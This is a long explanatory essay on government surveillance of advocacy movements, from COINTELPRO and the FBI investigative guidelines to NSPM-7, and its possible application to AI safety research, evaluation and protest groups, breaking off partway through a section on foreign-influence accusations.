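# State surveillance of advocacy movements and what it means for AI safety organizations

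## What state surveillance of advocacy is, and why AI safety groups may attract it

In state surveillance of advocacy, government bodies or firms working for them monitor people and organizations that try to change policy or public opinion by lawful means. Governments have watched trade unions, civil rights campaigners, opponents of wars, and critics of industries such as nuclear power and oil. Sometimes they had good reason to start, such as a bombing or a foreign intelligence service paying for influence, but they often continued long after finding nothing.

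AI safety organizations are a newer potential target of state surveillance. They are groups outside government that work to reduce serious risks from AI through research, model testing, policy advocacy or protest. Some want companies to slow or pause development of the most advanced systems. The US government regards those systems as a source of military and economic power, so it may want to know who is calling for a slowdown and who funds them.

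### Collecting, investigating and disrupting

People often use the word "surveillance" for three different things a government can do: collect information about a group, investigate a crime that someone in or near the group may have committed, and act to weaken the group.

A criminal investigation is the easiest to recognize because it has a beginning and an end. It begins when a crime has happened or someone seems to be planning one. The police look for evidence, and prosecutors then bring a charge or drop the matter. The law limits how the police may gather evidence, and a defendant can see it and challenge how it was obtained. *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the report of the Church Committee's US Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, contrasts these protections with a different kind of work that had no comparable ones.

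That work was intelligence collection, which does not require a crime. An agency opens a file because it wants to know what a group believes, who belongs to it and what it will do next. No event settles those questions, so nothing forces the agency to close the file. The FBI investigated the NAACP, the civil rights organization, for more than twenty-five years to find out whether it had Communist connections. A report from the first year found that the NAACP tended to avoid such connections, and according to the Church Committee, the FBI found no later evidence to rebut that.

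Acting to weaken a group can mean planting damaging stories about its leaders, scaring off its donors or setting its members against one another. The best-known American case is COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret programs against domestic political groups between 1956 and 1971. The senators also listed a step between collecting information and acting to weaken a group, which is passing the information to others. This step does a good deal of harm. In some cases, for example, the FBI showed activists' files to their employers.

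In practice these purposes overlap, because one informant can serve all three. The sociologist Marx (1979), in *External Efforts to Damage or Facilitate Social Movements*, judged that gathering information was probably the largest part of what authorities did about movements, and a prerequisite for most of the rest. He also thought that agencies never used the vast majority of what they gathered. Disruption usually starts from a file, but most files lead to no further action, so a group that discovers a file on itself can't conclude that disruption will follow. Even without further action, Marx pointed out, a movement that knows it is being watched may become less open and less democratic, spend scarce money on security, and lose people who would otherwise have joined.

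### Who does it

Many democracies separate domestic intelligence from policing. In Britain, for example, officers of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, have no power of arrest. In the United States, the FBI does both jobs. *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?* (2026), a sharply critical briefing on the FBI by the civil liberties group Defending Rights & Dissent, counts 280 Joint Terrorism Task Forces, in which the FBI deputizes local police as counterterrorism agents. These officers typically follow federal guidelines, which are looser than many police departments' own rules.

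The FBI's double role matters because American law sets different rules for two kinds of wiretap. In criminal and domestic security cases, agents need an ordinary warrant. Foreign intelligence wiretaps go through a secret court, created by Congress in 1978, where only the government appears. A suspicion of foreign ties can therefore move an inquiry from the ordinary courts to the secret one. The FBI says it does not investigate protected speech or peaceful protest, only violence, including violence by people who "hijack" lawful events. Defending Rights & Dissent reports this position and disputes it.

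Police forces also run their own intelligence units, and since the attacks of September 11, 2001 they have done much of this work through fusion centers, offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Sledge and Biddle (2026) report in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* that a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department sent a warning about opponents of AI data centers through the national network of these offices.

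A legislative committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records, though it cannot tap phones. In July 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed The People's Forum, a New York activist group that has led protests against immigration raids and the war in Gaza. The subpoena demanded contracts and communications with foreign entities, and information about donors and grant recipients (Sundaram, 2026, *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*). The committee's chairman said the records would help expose Chinese influence operations, while the group's director called the subpoena a political attack on free speech. Unlike a target of covert surveillance, the group knows what the committee wants, and its lawyers can respond.

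Tax authorities hold financial records on every registered charity and can threaten its tax exemption. Between 1969 and 1973, the US Internal Revenue Service built intelligence files on more than 11,000 individuals and groups and started some tax investigations for political reasons. Agencies with even less business in domestic politics also kept files on Americans. By the Church Committee's estimate, the US Army kept files on 100,000 Americans between the mid-1960s and 1971, and the CIA, whose work is abroad, opened files on about 7,200 Americans and over 100 domestic groups.

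States can also buy surveillance of their critics from private contractors. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, apologized because the state's homeland security office had hired a firm that produced alarming reports on advocacy groups, including opponents of gas fracking.

### What AI safety organizations hold

AI safety organizations do very different kinds of work, so what an agency could learn from them also varies. Many combine two or more of the roles below.

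| Kind of organization | What it does | What a state might want from it |
|---|---|---|
| Research institute | Studies how AI systems fail and how to make them safer | Unpublished results, including ways around a model's safeguards; letters to and from company researchers |
| Model evaluator | Tests companies' models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release | Findings on what a model can do in hacking or biology; confidential company information; login credentials |
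| Policy group | Drafts proposals and lobbies legislators | Donor records; strategy papers; names of officials and company staff who speak to it in confidence |
| Protest group | Organizes demonstrations and public campaigns | Member and volunteer lists; chat logs; plans for upcoming actions |

Agencies that monitor advocacy groups have long sought their member lists. Marx wrote that American authorities gave membership and mailing lists high priority, even where getting them meant breaking and entering. Today an agency may not need to break in to learn who belongs to a group. For example, PauseAI, a protest group founded in the Netherlands in 2023 that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, runs a server on the chat service Discord that anyone can join.

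That server came under scrutiny in April 2026, after a man allegedly tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the suspect had posted 34 messages there over two years. PauseAI said that none of them explicitly called for violence and that the man had never been a member. The problem was worse for Stop AI, a smaller group whose two founders had been involved in PauseAI until Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organization PauseAI US, threw them out. She says she did so because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told the police that one of those founders was threatening to murder people at its offices. Stop AI says that it removed both founders that year and remains committed to nonviolence.

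Police have a legitimate job to do in these cases. Officers who read the suspect's 34 messages are investigating a crime, but if they stay on the server to read everyone else's, they are collecting intelligence on a movement. People disagree about how much the investigation justifies the intelligence collection. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating people who want to destroy technology with people who want to regulate or pause it.

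Donor records show which funders a group depends on. PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that published a widely read open letter in 2023 calling for a pause. When a movement has only a few large funders, a state can easily identify them and cut off the money. The FBI once congratulated itself on cutting off a source of money for Martin Luther King's organization, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference.

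AI safety groups may also have contacts inside AI companies and findings on dangerous capabilities. Earlier protest groups had little of either. Evaluators and policy groups talk to engineers at AI companies, sometimes without the company's knowledge. Eight of those companies agreed in May 2026 to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks, so some of what their engineers know is now probably classified. Defending Rights & Dissent notes that the FBI's counterintelligence division increasingly investigates people who leak classified information to the press, and it could take an interest in a safety group's contacts for that reason. An executive order of June 2026 also provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). An evaluator may therefore have test results on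 its laptops of a kind that the government would classify.

### AI as a strategic industry

A strategic industry is one that a government treats as vital to national security or economic power. The US government openly treats AI as one. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The reason, according to the text annotated in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a series from a Washington security think tank, is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* quotes the stated goal as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance."

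A year later, the military side had moved from stating ambitions to buying AI. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a White House fact sheet, describes a June 2026 memorandum that requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors. Agencies must also ensure that no company or other party can, without prior approval, disable or degrade an AI system that soldiers depend on.

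Some people want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, the legal category that covers dams, nuclear plants and hospitals. According to *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026), this would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about US citizens. The article also claims, based on unnamed sources, that designation would largely serve to increase surveillance of AI's critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that itself lobbies for AI safeguards, argued for designation in a 20-page report in August, on the grounds that nearly every other critical sector now relies on AI. The designation it wants for security reasons could expose other AI safety organizations to surveillance.

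People who see AI as a source of national power can easily come to see its critics as a threat. They reason that the country that leads in AI will have the stronger economy and army, and that China will not slow down just because Americans do. On this view, anyone who slows American AI helps China, whatever their reasons. *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, warning against moves that would "just hand the whole ball game to China."

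Advocates of a pause dispute both premises. Many of them want an international agreement that would also bind China, and they doubt that an AI nobody can control would benefit the country that built it. Even if the argument is sound, it concerns only the effect of a slowdown. It is not evidence about anyone's motives or funders, and a citizen whose arguments about domestic policy incidentally benefit a rival country has committed no crime.

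On September 14, 2026, Trump posted that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centers, that "the only one that is happy about it is China," and that traitors should beware. He treated opposition that he said pleased China as a sign of disloyalty. The Altoona Mirror's *Trump calls data center concerns a 'conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he was answering Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, three of the country's most important AI executives, who had asked for more government oversight. His suspicion also extends to a great many ordinary people. Hampton's *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which 71% of Americans, and 63% of Republicans, opposed a data center in their area.

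Yet the same government wants much of what safety organizations produce. The White House's plan includes research on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and control, an "AI Evaluations Ecosystem", and tests of frontier models for national security risks. The June memorandum sets up a reserve of AI experts from outside government. Two weeks after the posts about traitors, six companies signed an accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as deliberately light-touch, and it leaves the companies to police themselves, but companies that follow it will need outside evaluators.

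A model evaluator may therefore advise one part of the government while another part worries about what the evaluator knows. A protest group has less to offer the government and fewer allies in office, so it is probably more likely to be treated simply as a problem. The White House's promise that the national security agencies will never use AI for "unlawful surveillance" of Americans offers little reassurance to either, because reading public posts is generally lawful, as are many other kinds of monitoring.

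### How surveillance comes to light

No agency publishes a list of the groups it is watching, and the people it keeps files on have difficulty finding out. The Church Committee observed that covert action can lead someone to lose a job or a marriage without ever suspecting the government. People cannot challenge such action in court if they do not know about it.

Outsiders learn of state surveillance in a few ways. Someone may leak a document, such as the Philadelphia bulletin, which was marked "for official use only." A lawsuit may force an agency to hand over its papers, or a legislature may hold an inquiry with access to the files. Journalists and campaigners can also request records under freedom of information laws, though the agency may withhold some of them.

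Abusive operations are more likely than others to become public in these ways, because people leak and sue over things that outrage them, and reporters prefer a scandal to a file that an officer closed after a month. Nobody has the real figures, but as an illustration, suppose that 100 of 1,000 operations are abusive, and that one in five of the abusive ones becomes public but only one in fifty of the rest. The public would then hear of 20 abusive operations and 18 others, and would conclude that more than half of all surveillance is abusive when the true figure is 10%.

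Operations that prevented harm may also be missing from the record because disclosing them could expose an informant or a method. The senators of 1976, who were critical of the agencies, accepted that intelligence work had at times stopped bombings and foreign spying. Agencies like to publicize their successes, and arrests lead to open trials, so the hidden successes are more likely to be those that ended quietly, for example with a warning and an abandoned plan. But the record also omits disruption campaigns that worked perfectly, because their victims saw only bad luck or a quarrel among friends.

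Academic research has not filled the gap. *What Makes Protest Dangerous?* (2014) notes that scholars had mostly studied the open ways states control movements, and that no one had yet tested the common belief that surveillance of movements became routine after 2001.

The best figures come from inquiries that could count an agency's files, because those totals do not depend on which cases leaked or caused a scandal. The Church Committee found that FBI headquarters had over 500,000 domestic intelligence files and that the Bureau opened 65,000 of them in 1972 alone. These totals are good evidence of how far an agency can go without oversight. But they are half a century old and count paper files, most of which covered more than one person or group, so they tell us little about how likely a particular AI safety organization is to have a file today.

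## How agencies decide that a movement is a threat

Officials usually come to see a movement as dangerous through a series of small steps, and rarely through a single decision. Someone coins a label for a new kind of extremist, and analysts draw up indicators, the signs by which an officer might recognize one. The analysts search news stories and public posts for those signs, then send a bulletin on their findings to other agencies. An officer who reads the bulletin may look into a local group, and if anything suspicious turns up, the agency opens an investigation. An agency that receives a tip about an actual plot can skip most of these steps. Without such a tip, officials can take the early steps with hardly any facts, and each step makes the next look more reasonable.

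### The label and the bulletin

In May 2026, WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into...*, which summarizes WIRED's findings, describes agencies turning their attention to "anti-technology extremists" because they fear that the growing backlash against AI will lead to "anti-tech violent extremism."

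Agencies have a legitimate reason to label cases by category, since labels help an officer with an unusual case find similar ones. But "anti-tech violent extremism" combines violence with an opinion that is legal to hold, and only the word "violent" keeps the category small. That word is easily dropped, as it is in "anti-technology extremists," which could describe anyone with strong views about AI.

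One New York report treated fear of an AI catastrophe as a warning sign. Such fear is close to useless for finding attackers, even though a person who thinks a company is about to kill everyone has a stronger motive for violence than a person who dislikes the noise of a data center. Nearly everyone who works at an AI safety organization has this fear to some degree, and so do some of the people building the technology. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that AI posed a risk of extinction.

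The Philadelphia fusion center's December 2025 bulletin shows how little evidence a warning can rest on. The center's analysts wrote that domestic violent extremists, from white supremacists to anarchists, were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers, both physically and by hacking. Sledge and Biddle found that the analysts based this on news reports and social media posts. One anonymous user had "indicated a desire to 'burn down' data centers." Other examples included a Facebook meme and references to the fictional movement against robots in the novel *Dune*.

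The analysts listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. The First Amendment protects speech and peaceful assembly, so they were treating the use of a constitutional right as a sign of danger. They admitted to "a lack of specific information on plans to target AI data centers" in the area, but told local officers that three planned facilities might attract protests.

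Police need to prepare for protests, and someone who writes about burning down buildings may deserve a closer look. The general worry also had some basis, since the alleged firebombing of Sam Altman's home came four months later. But that attack was on a house in San Francisco, and a list of angry posts about data centers in Pennsylvania would not have helped find the suspect. An officer in another state who received the bulletin from a police intelligence office would probably take it more seriously than the meme behind it.

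### What the FBI must know before it opens a file

The FBI conducts investigations under guidelines that the attorney general issues and can rewrite. No general statute sets out when it may investigate someone. Congress considered such a statute in the late 1970s, but according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005), it never passed one because the first guidelines seemed to have solved the problem.

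Attorney General Edward Levi issued the FBI's first investigative guidelines in 1976, after the Church Committee's revelations. They treated domestic terrorism as a matter of criminal law and no longer as a reason to collect intelligence. To open a full investigation, the FBI needed "specific and articulable facts" giving reason to believe that a person or group was or might be engaged in activities involving force or violence. Such facts are the predicate, meaning what an agency must know before its rules let it open a case.

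The number of domestic security investigations fell from 21,414 in July 1973 to 4,868 in March 1976, before the Levi guidelines took effect in April. The Inspector General's report attributes the fall to the guidelines, but most of it must have had other causes, perhaps the public scandal and the winding down of the anti-war movement. The guidelines probably still helped. *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Conduct of Domestic Intelligence Operations* (1977), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, credits them and the Justice Department's reviews with a "vital role" in narrowing the work. By 1978 the FBI's director, William Webster, was describing the Bureau as "practically out of the domestic security field."

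Some people in the FBI and several members of Congress thought Levi's restrictions went too far and kept agents from gathering intelligence before a disaster. In 1983 Attorney General William French Smith replaced Levi's test with a lower one, a "reasonable indication" that two or more people were pursuing political or social goals by means that involved both crime and force or violence. Agents still needed an objective basis, but not specific facts pointing to a past, present or imminent offense. Smith also allowed low-level monitoring of dormant groups but barred investigations based solely on someone's exercise of First Amendment rights.

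Rules like these work only if someone checks the facts agents present. In March 1983 the FBI opened a terrorism investigation of CISPES, a group that opposed US policy in El Salvador, based on claims from an informant whose background it had not checked. Headquarters told field offices to treat each of the group's roughly 180 chapters as a subject of the investigation. The FBI found nothing to support the informant's claims and closed the case two years later. Its director later told senators that the Bureau should never have opened it.

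After the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people in 1995, the FBI reinterpreted the 1983 test. Its agents had been looking for evidence of an imminent crime, but they could now investigate any group that advocated violence and was able to carry it out. The September 11, 2001 attacks led to further loosening of the rules in 2002.

In 2008 Attorney General Michael Mukasey merged several sets of rules into the Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations*. The guidelines introduced an important new type of inquiry, the assessment, which needs an authorized purpose but no factual predicate.

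| Level | What the FBI needs to open it | Time limit | What agents may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | An authorized purpose, such as preventing a federal crime | None set | Read public material and government records, interview people, recruit and use informants, follow people in public, subpoena the names behind phone and email accounts |
| Preliminary investigation | Information or an allegation that points to a possible crime or national security threat | Six months, with extensions | Use any lawful method except wiretaps, searches that need a warrant, and some foreign intelligence collection |
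| Full investigation | An "articulable factual basis" that reasonably indicates a crime or threat | None set | Use all lawful methods |
| Enterprise investigation (a full investigation of a group) | The same kind of factual basis, for terrorism, racketeering or political violence that breaks federal law | None set | Use all lawful methods, and examine the group's members, finances and goals |

The test for a full investigation is still fairly close to Levi's, but agents can now do much more before meeting it. Under both Levi's rules and Smith's, they could not use informants during preliminary inquiries. Since 2008, they can recruit informants during an assessment, before they have any facts about the group.

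This change has a real justification, because agents who must have facts before they look will miss people whom nobody has reported. The guidelines state that the FBI "cannot be content to wait for leads to come in," and that agents should try to stop attacks before they happen. In *Attorney General Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations*, Valerie Caproni (2008), then the FBI's general counsel, told senators that the new rules were also clearer and more uniform than the old ones. She described the Bureau as turning into a domestic intelligence agency that also had a law enforcement mission.

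The 2008 guidelines keep the ban on monitoring people "solely" for First Amendment activity, but the word "solely" leaves a large gap. An agent could not give an AI protest group's opinions as the only reason for reading everything it publishes, but he could cite preventing attacks on data centers, which would be an authorized purpose. For a group that only speaks, the ban may therefore affect the agent's stated reason more than the monitoring itself.

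### The 2010 review of Greenpeace, PETA and the peace groups

The best evidence on why the FBI opens files on advocacy groups comes from a September 2010 review by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. Members of Congress had asked whether the FBI was targeting groups for their opinions. The review covered the FBI's work between 2001 and 2006 on Greenpeace USA, the animal rights group PETA, the Catholic Worker movement, a Pittsburgh peace group called the Thomas Merton Center, and one Quaker activist.

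The reviewers did not find that the FBI had targeted any of the groups because of their First Amendment activity. Agents had other reasons, some much stronger than others. In the PETA cases, they wanted to know whether the group or its leaders were funding or directing crimes by the Animal Liberation Front, which was a plausible question because the Front did commit crimes. One investigation of Greenpeace members in Alaska was based on evidence of possible damage to an energy facility, and the reviewers thought that was enough to justify it.

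FBI agents in Texas opened a full investigation of Greenpeace members who were planning protests against Exxon and Kimberly-Clark. The agents had little or no basis for suspecting a federal crime, yet they used surveillance and kept the case open for three years. One PETA case stayed open for six years. In Pittsburgh, agents opened inquiries into three people with weak justification and improperly used an informant to record what activists said. The FBI also filed some cases of nonviolent civil disobedience under "Acts of Terrorism," which put the people investigated on a watchlist during the investigation.

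The oddest case began on the day after Thanksgiving in 2002, when work was slow and an FBI supervisor sent a probationary agent to a Merton Center leafleting event to see whether any terrorism suspects turned up. The assignment broke no rules, but when the surveillance became public years later, the FBI claimed that the agent had been looking for a particular person of interest. Its director, Robert Mueller, repeated a version of this claim to Congress in good faith. The reviewers found no evidence for the claim and thought that FBI staff had more likely invented it than made a careless mistake.

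Both sides found something to like in the report. The FBI's deputy director, Timothy Murphy, welcomed the finding on motive and told reporters that the investigations had begun with tips about possible crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI improperly investigated activists, Justice Department review finds* (2010). Lawfare's *FBI Did Not Target Domestic Groups Based on 1st Amendment Activities* describes the report as exonerating the FBI on motive, while noting its criticism of weak predicates, the factual grounds for opening a case. These findings are compatible because an agent who feels no hostility to a group can still open a poorly founded case on it and forget to close it, leaving its members on a watchlist.

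The reviewers could judge the FBI's conduct only by the rules of the time, which predated assessments. One of the Pittsburgh inquiries broke those rules because it lacked a sufficient factual basis. Today an agent could open the same inquiry as an assessment, which requires no such basis. A new review might well therefore find fewer violations even if agents behaved the same way.

### What NSPM-7 changed

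On September 25, 2025, two weeks after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7). The Federal Register published it as *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025). It changed whom the agencies should look for and how hard they should look, but it created no new crimes and left the 2008 guidelines in place.

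In a memorandum, Trump ordered the Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate political violence and the people behind it, including the funders, officers and employees of organizations that aid it. Another clause covers nonprofits with close foreign ties. The Treasury is to trace the money, and the Internal Revenue Service is to make sure that no tax-exempt group finances violence. The memorandum also lists "common threads" in this violence, among them anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and "extremism on migration, race, and gender." Millions of peaceful people hold some of these opinions. The memorandum's list of politically motivated terrorist acts to prioritize includes trespass and civil disorder as well as assault.

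On December 4, Attorney General Pam Bondi's *Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum-7* (2025) turned the memorandum into orders with deadlines. Police and federal agencies had to refer any suspected domestic terrorism to the task forces, which were to "map the full network" of those responsible. Agencies had 14 days to search their files for material on Antifa, the loose anti-fascist movement. The FBI had 30 days to first report on its list of groups engaged in acts that "may constitute domestic terrorism," and had to provide updates every 30 days after that. It also had to set up cash rewards for information leading to the arrest of those groups' leaders. A footnote repeats that the government may not open an investigation based solely on protected speech.

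In *The Bondi Memo's Quiet Rewriting of Domestic Terrorism Rules*, Brzozowski (2025) makes the sharpest criticism, drawing on ten years as the Justice Department's counsel for domestic terrorism. He accepts that the footnote is accurate, but he expects agents to respond to funding and reporting deadlines. If headquarters asks every month about one category of extremist, he argues, field offices will find some. He also warns that a later administration could keep the same system and change the category, for example to "environmental extremists."

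He overstates his case when he describes lists built on "ideological indicia," because Bondi defined the list by what groups do. The word "may" still gives the FBI a lot of discretion, and groups on the list get no notice or hearing. He still seems right about incentives, since an office that must report every 30 days has a reason to keep looking even when it has found nothing.

Neither Trump's memorandum nor Bondi's order mentions AI. Both could still apply to parts of the AI safety movement, most obviously a group that blocks the entrance to an AI company's offices, since trespass is on the list. Bondi also cited a legal definition of terrorism that covers acts "potentially destructive of critical infrastructure." If the government designated AI as critical infrastructure, as some in the industry want, sabotage at a data center would fit that definition more easily. A research institute's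 papers are much further from anything either document describes.

By July 2026, Techdirt's *Trump Admin's Campaign Against 'Radical Left Terrorism'* (2026) was calling the memorandum the legal engine behind a wave of terrorism prosecutions of left-wing protesters. There are also signs that federal interest extends beyond these prosecutions. In January 2026 an FBI agent phoned a former member of the New York chapter of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for disruptive but nonviolent stunts. He thought the call was a scam. Some weeks later two agents, at least one from the Joint Terrorism Task Force, came to his home in upstate New York to ask about the group. He closed the door on them. He had not taken part in the group's actions for two years.

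The Intercept's *FBI Counterterrorism Agents Spent Weeks Seeking a Climate Activist* connects the visit to NSPM-7, citing an internal FBI report of related investigations in 27 locations, including New York. The link is possible but unproven. The FBI would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and agents had visited climate activists around Boston in March 2025, six months before Trump signed NSPM-7. A visit also doesn't show how far a case has gone, because agents can interview people during an assessment. These two may have had no evidence against anyone. The group's lawyer, Ron Kuby, thought otherwise because the agents had gone to so much trouble to find one man.

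### The attacks, and the case for looking early

The government's strongest argument is that people have been attacked. The man accused of trying to firebomb Altman's home could have killed people inside. Someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman in a year when towns across the country were fighting over data centers. Local politicians usually have no security staff, so a few such attacks could frighten many of them out of office or into voting differently, which would harm democracy just as surveillance can.

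Investigators have also linked several killings since 2022 to the Zizians, a small group whose members came from Bay Area circles worried about AI risk. The dead include a California landlord and a Border Patrol agent shot in Vermont in January 2025. None of the killings targeted the AI industry, so they are weak evidence that opposition to AI leads to violence. They do show that a few people on the edge of a thoughtful and mostly peaceful community can become very dangerous, and that their friends may not be able to stop them.

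NSPM-7 is based on a longer list of attacks, including Kirk's murder, the 2024 killing of a health insurance executive, two attempts on Trump's life and a shooting at an immigration office in Dallas. The memorandum attributes the violence to organized campaigns. That may be true of some of it, but a list of attacks by different people is not evidence that anyone organized them.

The agencies deny that they investigate people for their opinions. Defending Rights & Dissent quotes former FBI director Christopher Wray, who told critics that the Bureau's investigations were "properly predicated." Even if that is legally true, it offers little reassurance, because the FBI needs so little to open a preliminary investigation.

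A better argument for looking early is that waiting for an explicit threat can mean waiting too long. If PauseAI is right that the Altman suspect never explicitly called for violence on its server, an officer who searched his messages there only for threats would have missed him. But it is hard to see what else the officer should have searched for. If the suspect wrote much as other worried people on the server did, any rule broad enough to catch him would have caught many of them too.

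### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that 1,000,000 people post hostile things about AI companies and that 10 of them are planning violence. An agency has an indicator that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. This indicator would be far better than a meme about *Dune*, but it would still flag about 10,000 people who are not planning violence.

The indicator also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. The agency therefore has about 10,009 flags, of which 9 are right, or fewer than one in a thousand. Although the indicator clears 99% of innocent people, nearly all its flags are wrong because the people the agency is looking for are so rare.

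The general rule is easiest to see with odds:

odds that a flagged person is planning violence = (planners ÷ everyone else) × (share of planners flagged ÷ share of everyone else flagged)

In the example, the odds that a flagged person is planning violence are (10 ÷ 999,990) × (90% ÷ 1%), or about 0.0009. The indicator raised the odds 90-fold, from about one in 100,000. Suppose the indicator were instead "disruptive First Amendment activity." If planners were three times as likely as other angry posters to join a rowdy protest, which may be an overestimate, only about one flagged person in 33,000 would be planning violence.

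Defenders of early screening can answer that a flag is not an accusation. Doctors screen for rare diseases even though most positive results will be false, because a second test is a small burden compared with a missed cancer. How well this works for police depends on what they do with a flag. If an officer glances at a public profile, sees nothing and deletes the note, the harm is small. If each flag takes five hours to check, 10,000 of them will keep about 25 officers from following up real threats for a year. If each flag leads to a permanent record or a visit from a counterterrorism agent, the screening harms thousands of innocent people for the sake of the 9 correct flags.

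Better indicators would help a great deal. Specific threats against a named person, attempts to get weapons or explosives, and reconnaissance of a building are all much rarer among harmless people than angry posts. Suppose an agency using a combination of these signs identifies only 6 of the 10 planners but wrongly flags just one in 100,000 of the others. It would then have 16 names, 6 of them correct. Officers could investigate 16 people properly, and a judge might well agree that they had grounds to.

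This method, however, misses 4 planners, while the broader one misses 1. No indicator avoids this tradeoff entirely, and an agency whose officials will face public anger after any attack has strong reason to prefer the broader list. But the 3 additional planners on that list are among 10,009 names, and an overworked officer may never get to them.

Real investigations succeed more often than the example, because agents usually have more evidence than a post, but many still find no threat. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, Congress's auditors studied the FBI's international terrorism cases from the 1980s and found that the FBI had closed about 67% of them for lack of evidence that the subjects were engaged in terrorism. In nearly half the cases, the FBI had also indexed information about people who were not under investigation.

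Police can also protect likely targets without first deciding which critics are dangerous. The 2008 guidelines let the FBI investigate for protective purposes. The Philadelphia analysts already knew where the three planned data centers would be, so they could have advised the owners on fences and cameras and told local officers whom to call about a specific threat, without treating protest as a warning sign.

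## When critics are accused of serving a foreign power

Suspicion of foreign influence can last much longer than suspicion of violence. An agency that suspects a movement of violence eventually has to find some or explain why it is still looking. But foreign governments do try to sway American politics, and they hide it when they can, so a movement can't easily prove that it has no secret sponsor. An agency can also use this suspicion against people who are obviously peaceful.

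The accusation usually begins with a foreign government that would gain if an industry slowed down. The accuser then finds a link between that government and the industry's critics, such as a donation or a friendly article in the state press, and concludes that the government is directing them. The foreign interest and the link are often real, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, and it makes the critics look like foreign agents rather than citizens with an opinion.

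Sometimes the accusation is true. In September 2024 a Florida jury convicted three members of the Uhuru Movement, a Black socialist group, of conspiring to act as agents of Russia, but acquitted them of acting as unregistered agents. Prosecutors had shown that a man in Moscow who worked with Russian intelligence had paid for some of the group's activities and suggested others. The three insist that they acted of their own accord, according to *Malign Influence or Free Speech*, an article from C-Fam, a Catholic advocacy group.

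### Shared aims, amplification, funding and control

Accusers tend to run together four claims that need quite different evidence.

The weakest evidence is that a movement and a foreign government share aims. This is easy to show but nearly worthless, because it could be just as true if they had never been in contact. A rival country gains from almost any successful opposition to a pipeline, a weapon or a war. In 2020 Representative Liz Cheney asked the Justice Department to investigate environmental groups because their "anti-fracking" agendas matched the interests of Russia and China, according to ICNL's *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*, a tracker kept by a group that specializes in nonprofit law. The same reasoning would cast suspicion on American farmers who lobby against tariffs on China.

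Amplification means a foreign government spreads a movement's message through its own media or fake accounts. Investigators can often prove this, but it is evidence about the government's behavior, and the movement usually can't prevent it. Its importance depends on how many people saw the material and whether it changed anyone's mind. Propagandists tend to pick arguments that are already popular, so amplification may be a result of a movement's success rather than its cause.

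Funding leaves records. To use them as evidence, an accuser needs to know where the money came from originally, what it paid for and how much of the group's budget it covered. Donors can influence a group without giving orders, since a group that depends on one donor soon learns what that donor likes. But a private foundation abroad is not a foreign government, and its funding is little evidence of what that government wants.

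Control means that the foreign power decides what the group does. The evidence would be instructions, payments for particular tasks, or an abrupt change of position that nothing else explains. The Justice Department's *Recent Cases* describes how the lobbyist Barry Bennett secretly ran a separate company for a foreign government, which paid it to disparage a regional rival. Prosecutors had evidence of a payment for a particular task, and Bennett agreed to pay a $100,000 fine.

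### Nuclear weapons, Indian coal and Canadian oil

The campaign for a nuclear freeze began in 1980, when the American arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people marched for it in New York. That October President Reagan told veterans in Ohio that people who wanted "the weakening of America" were manipulating the movement's honest supporters. In November he said foreign agents had been sent to help start and sustain the movement.

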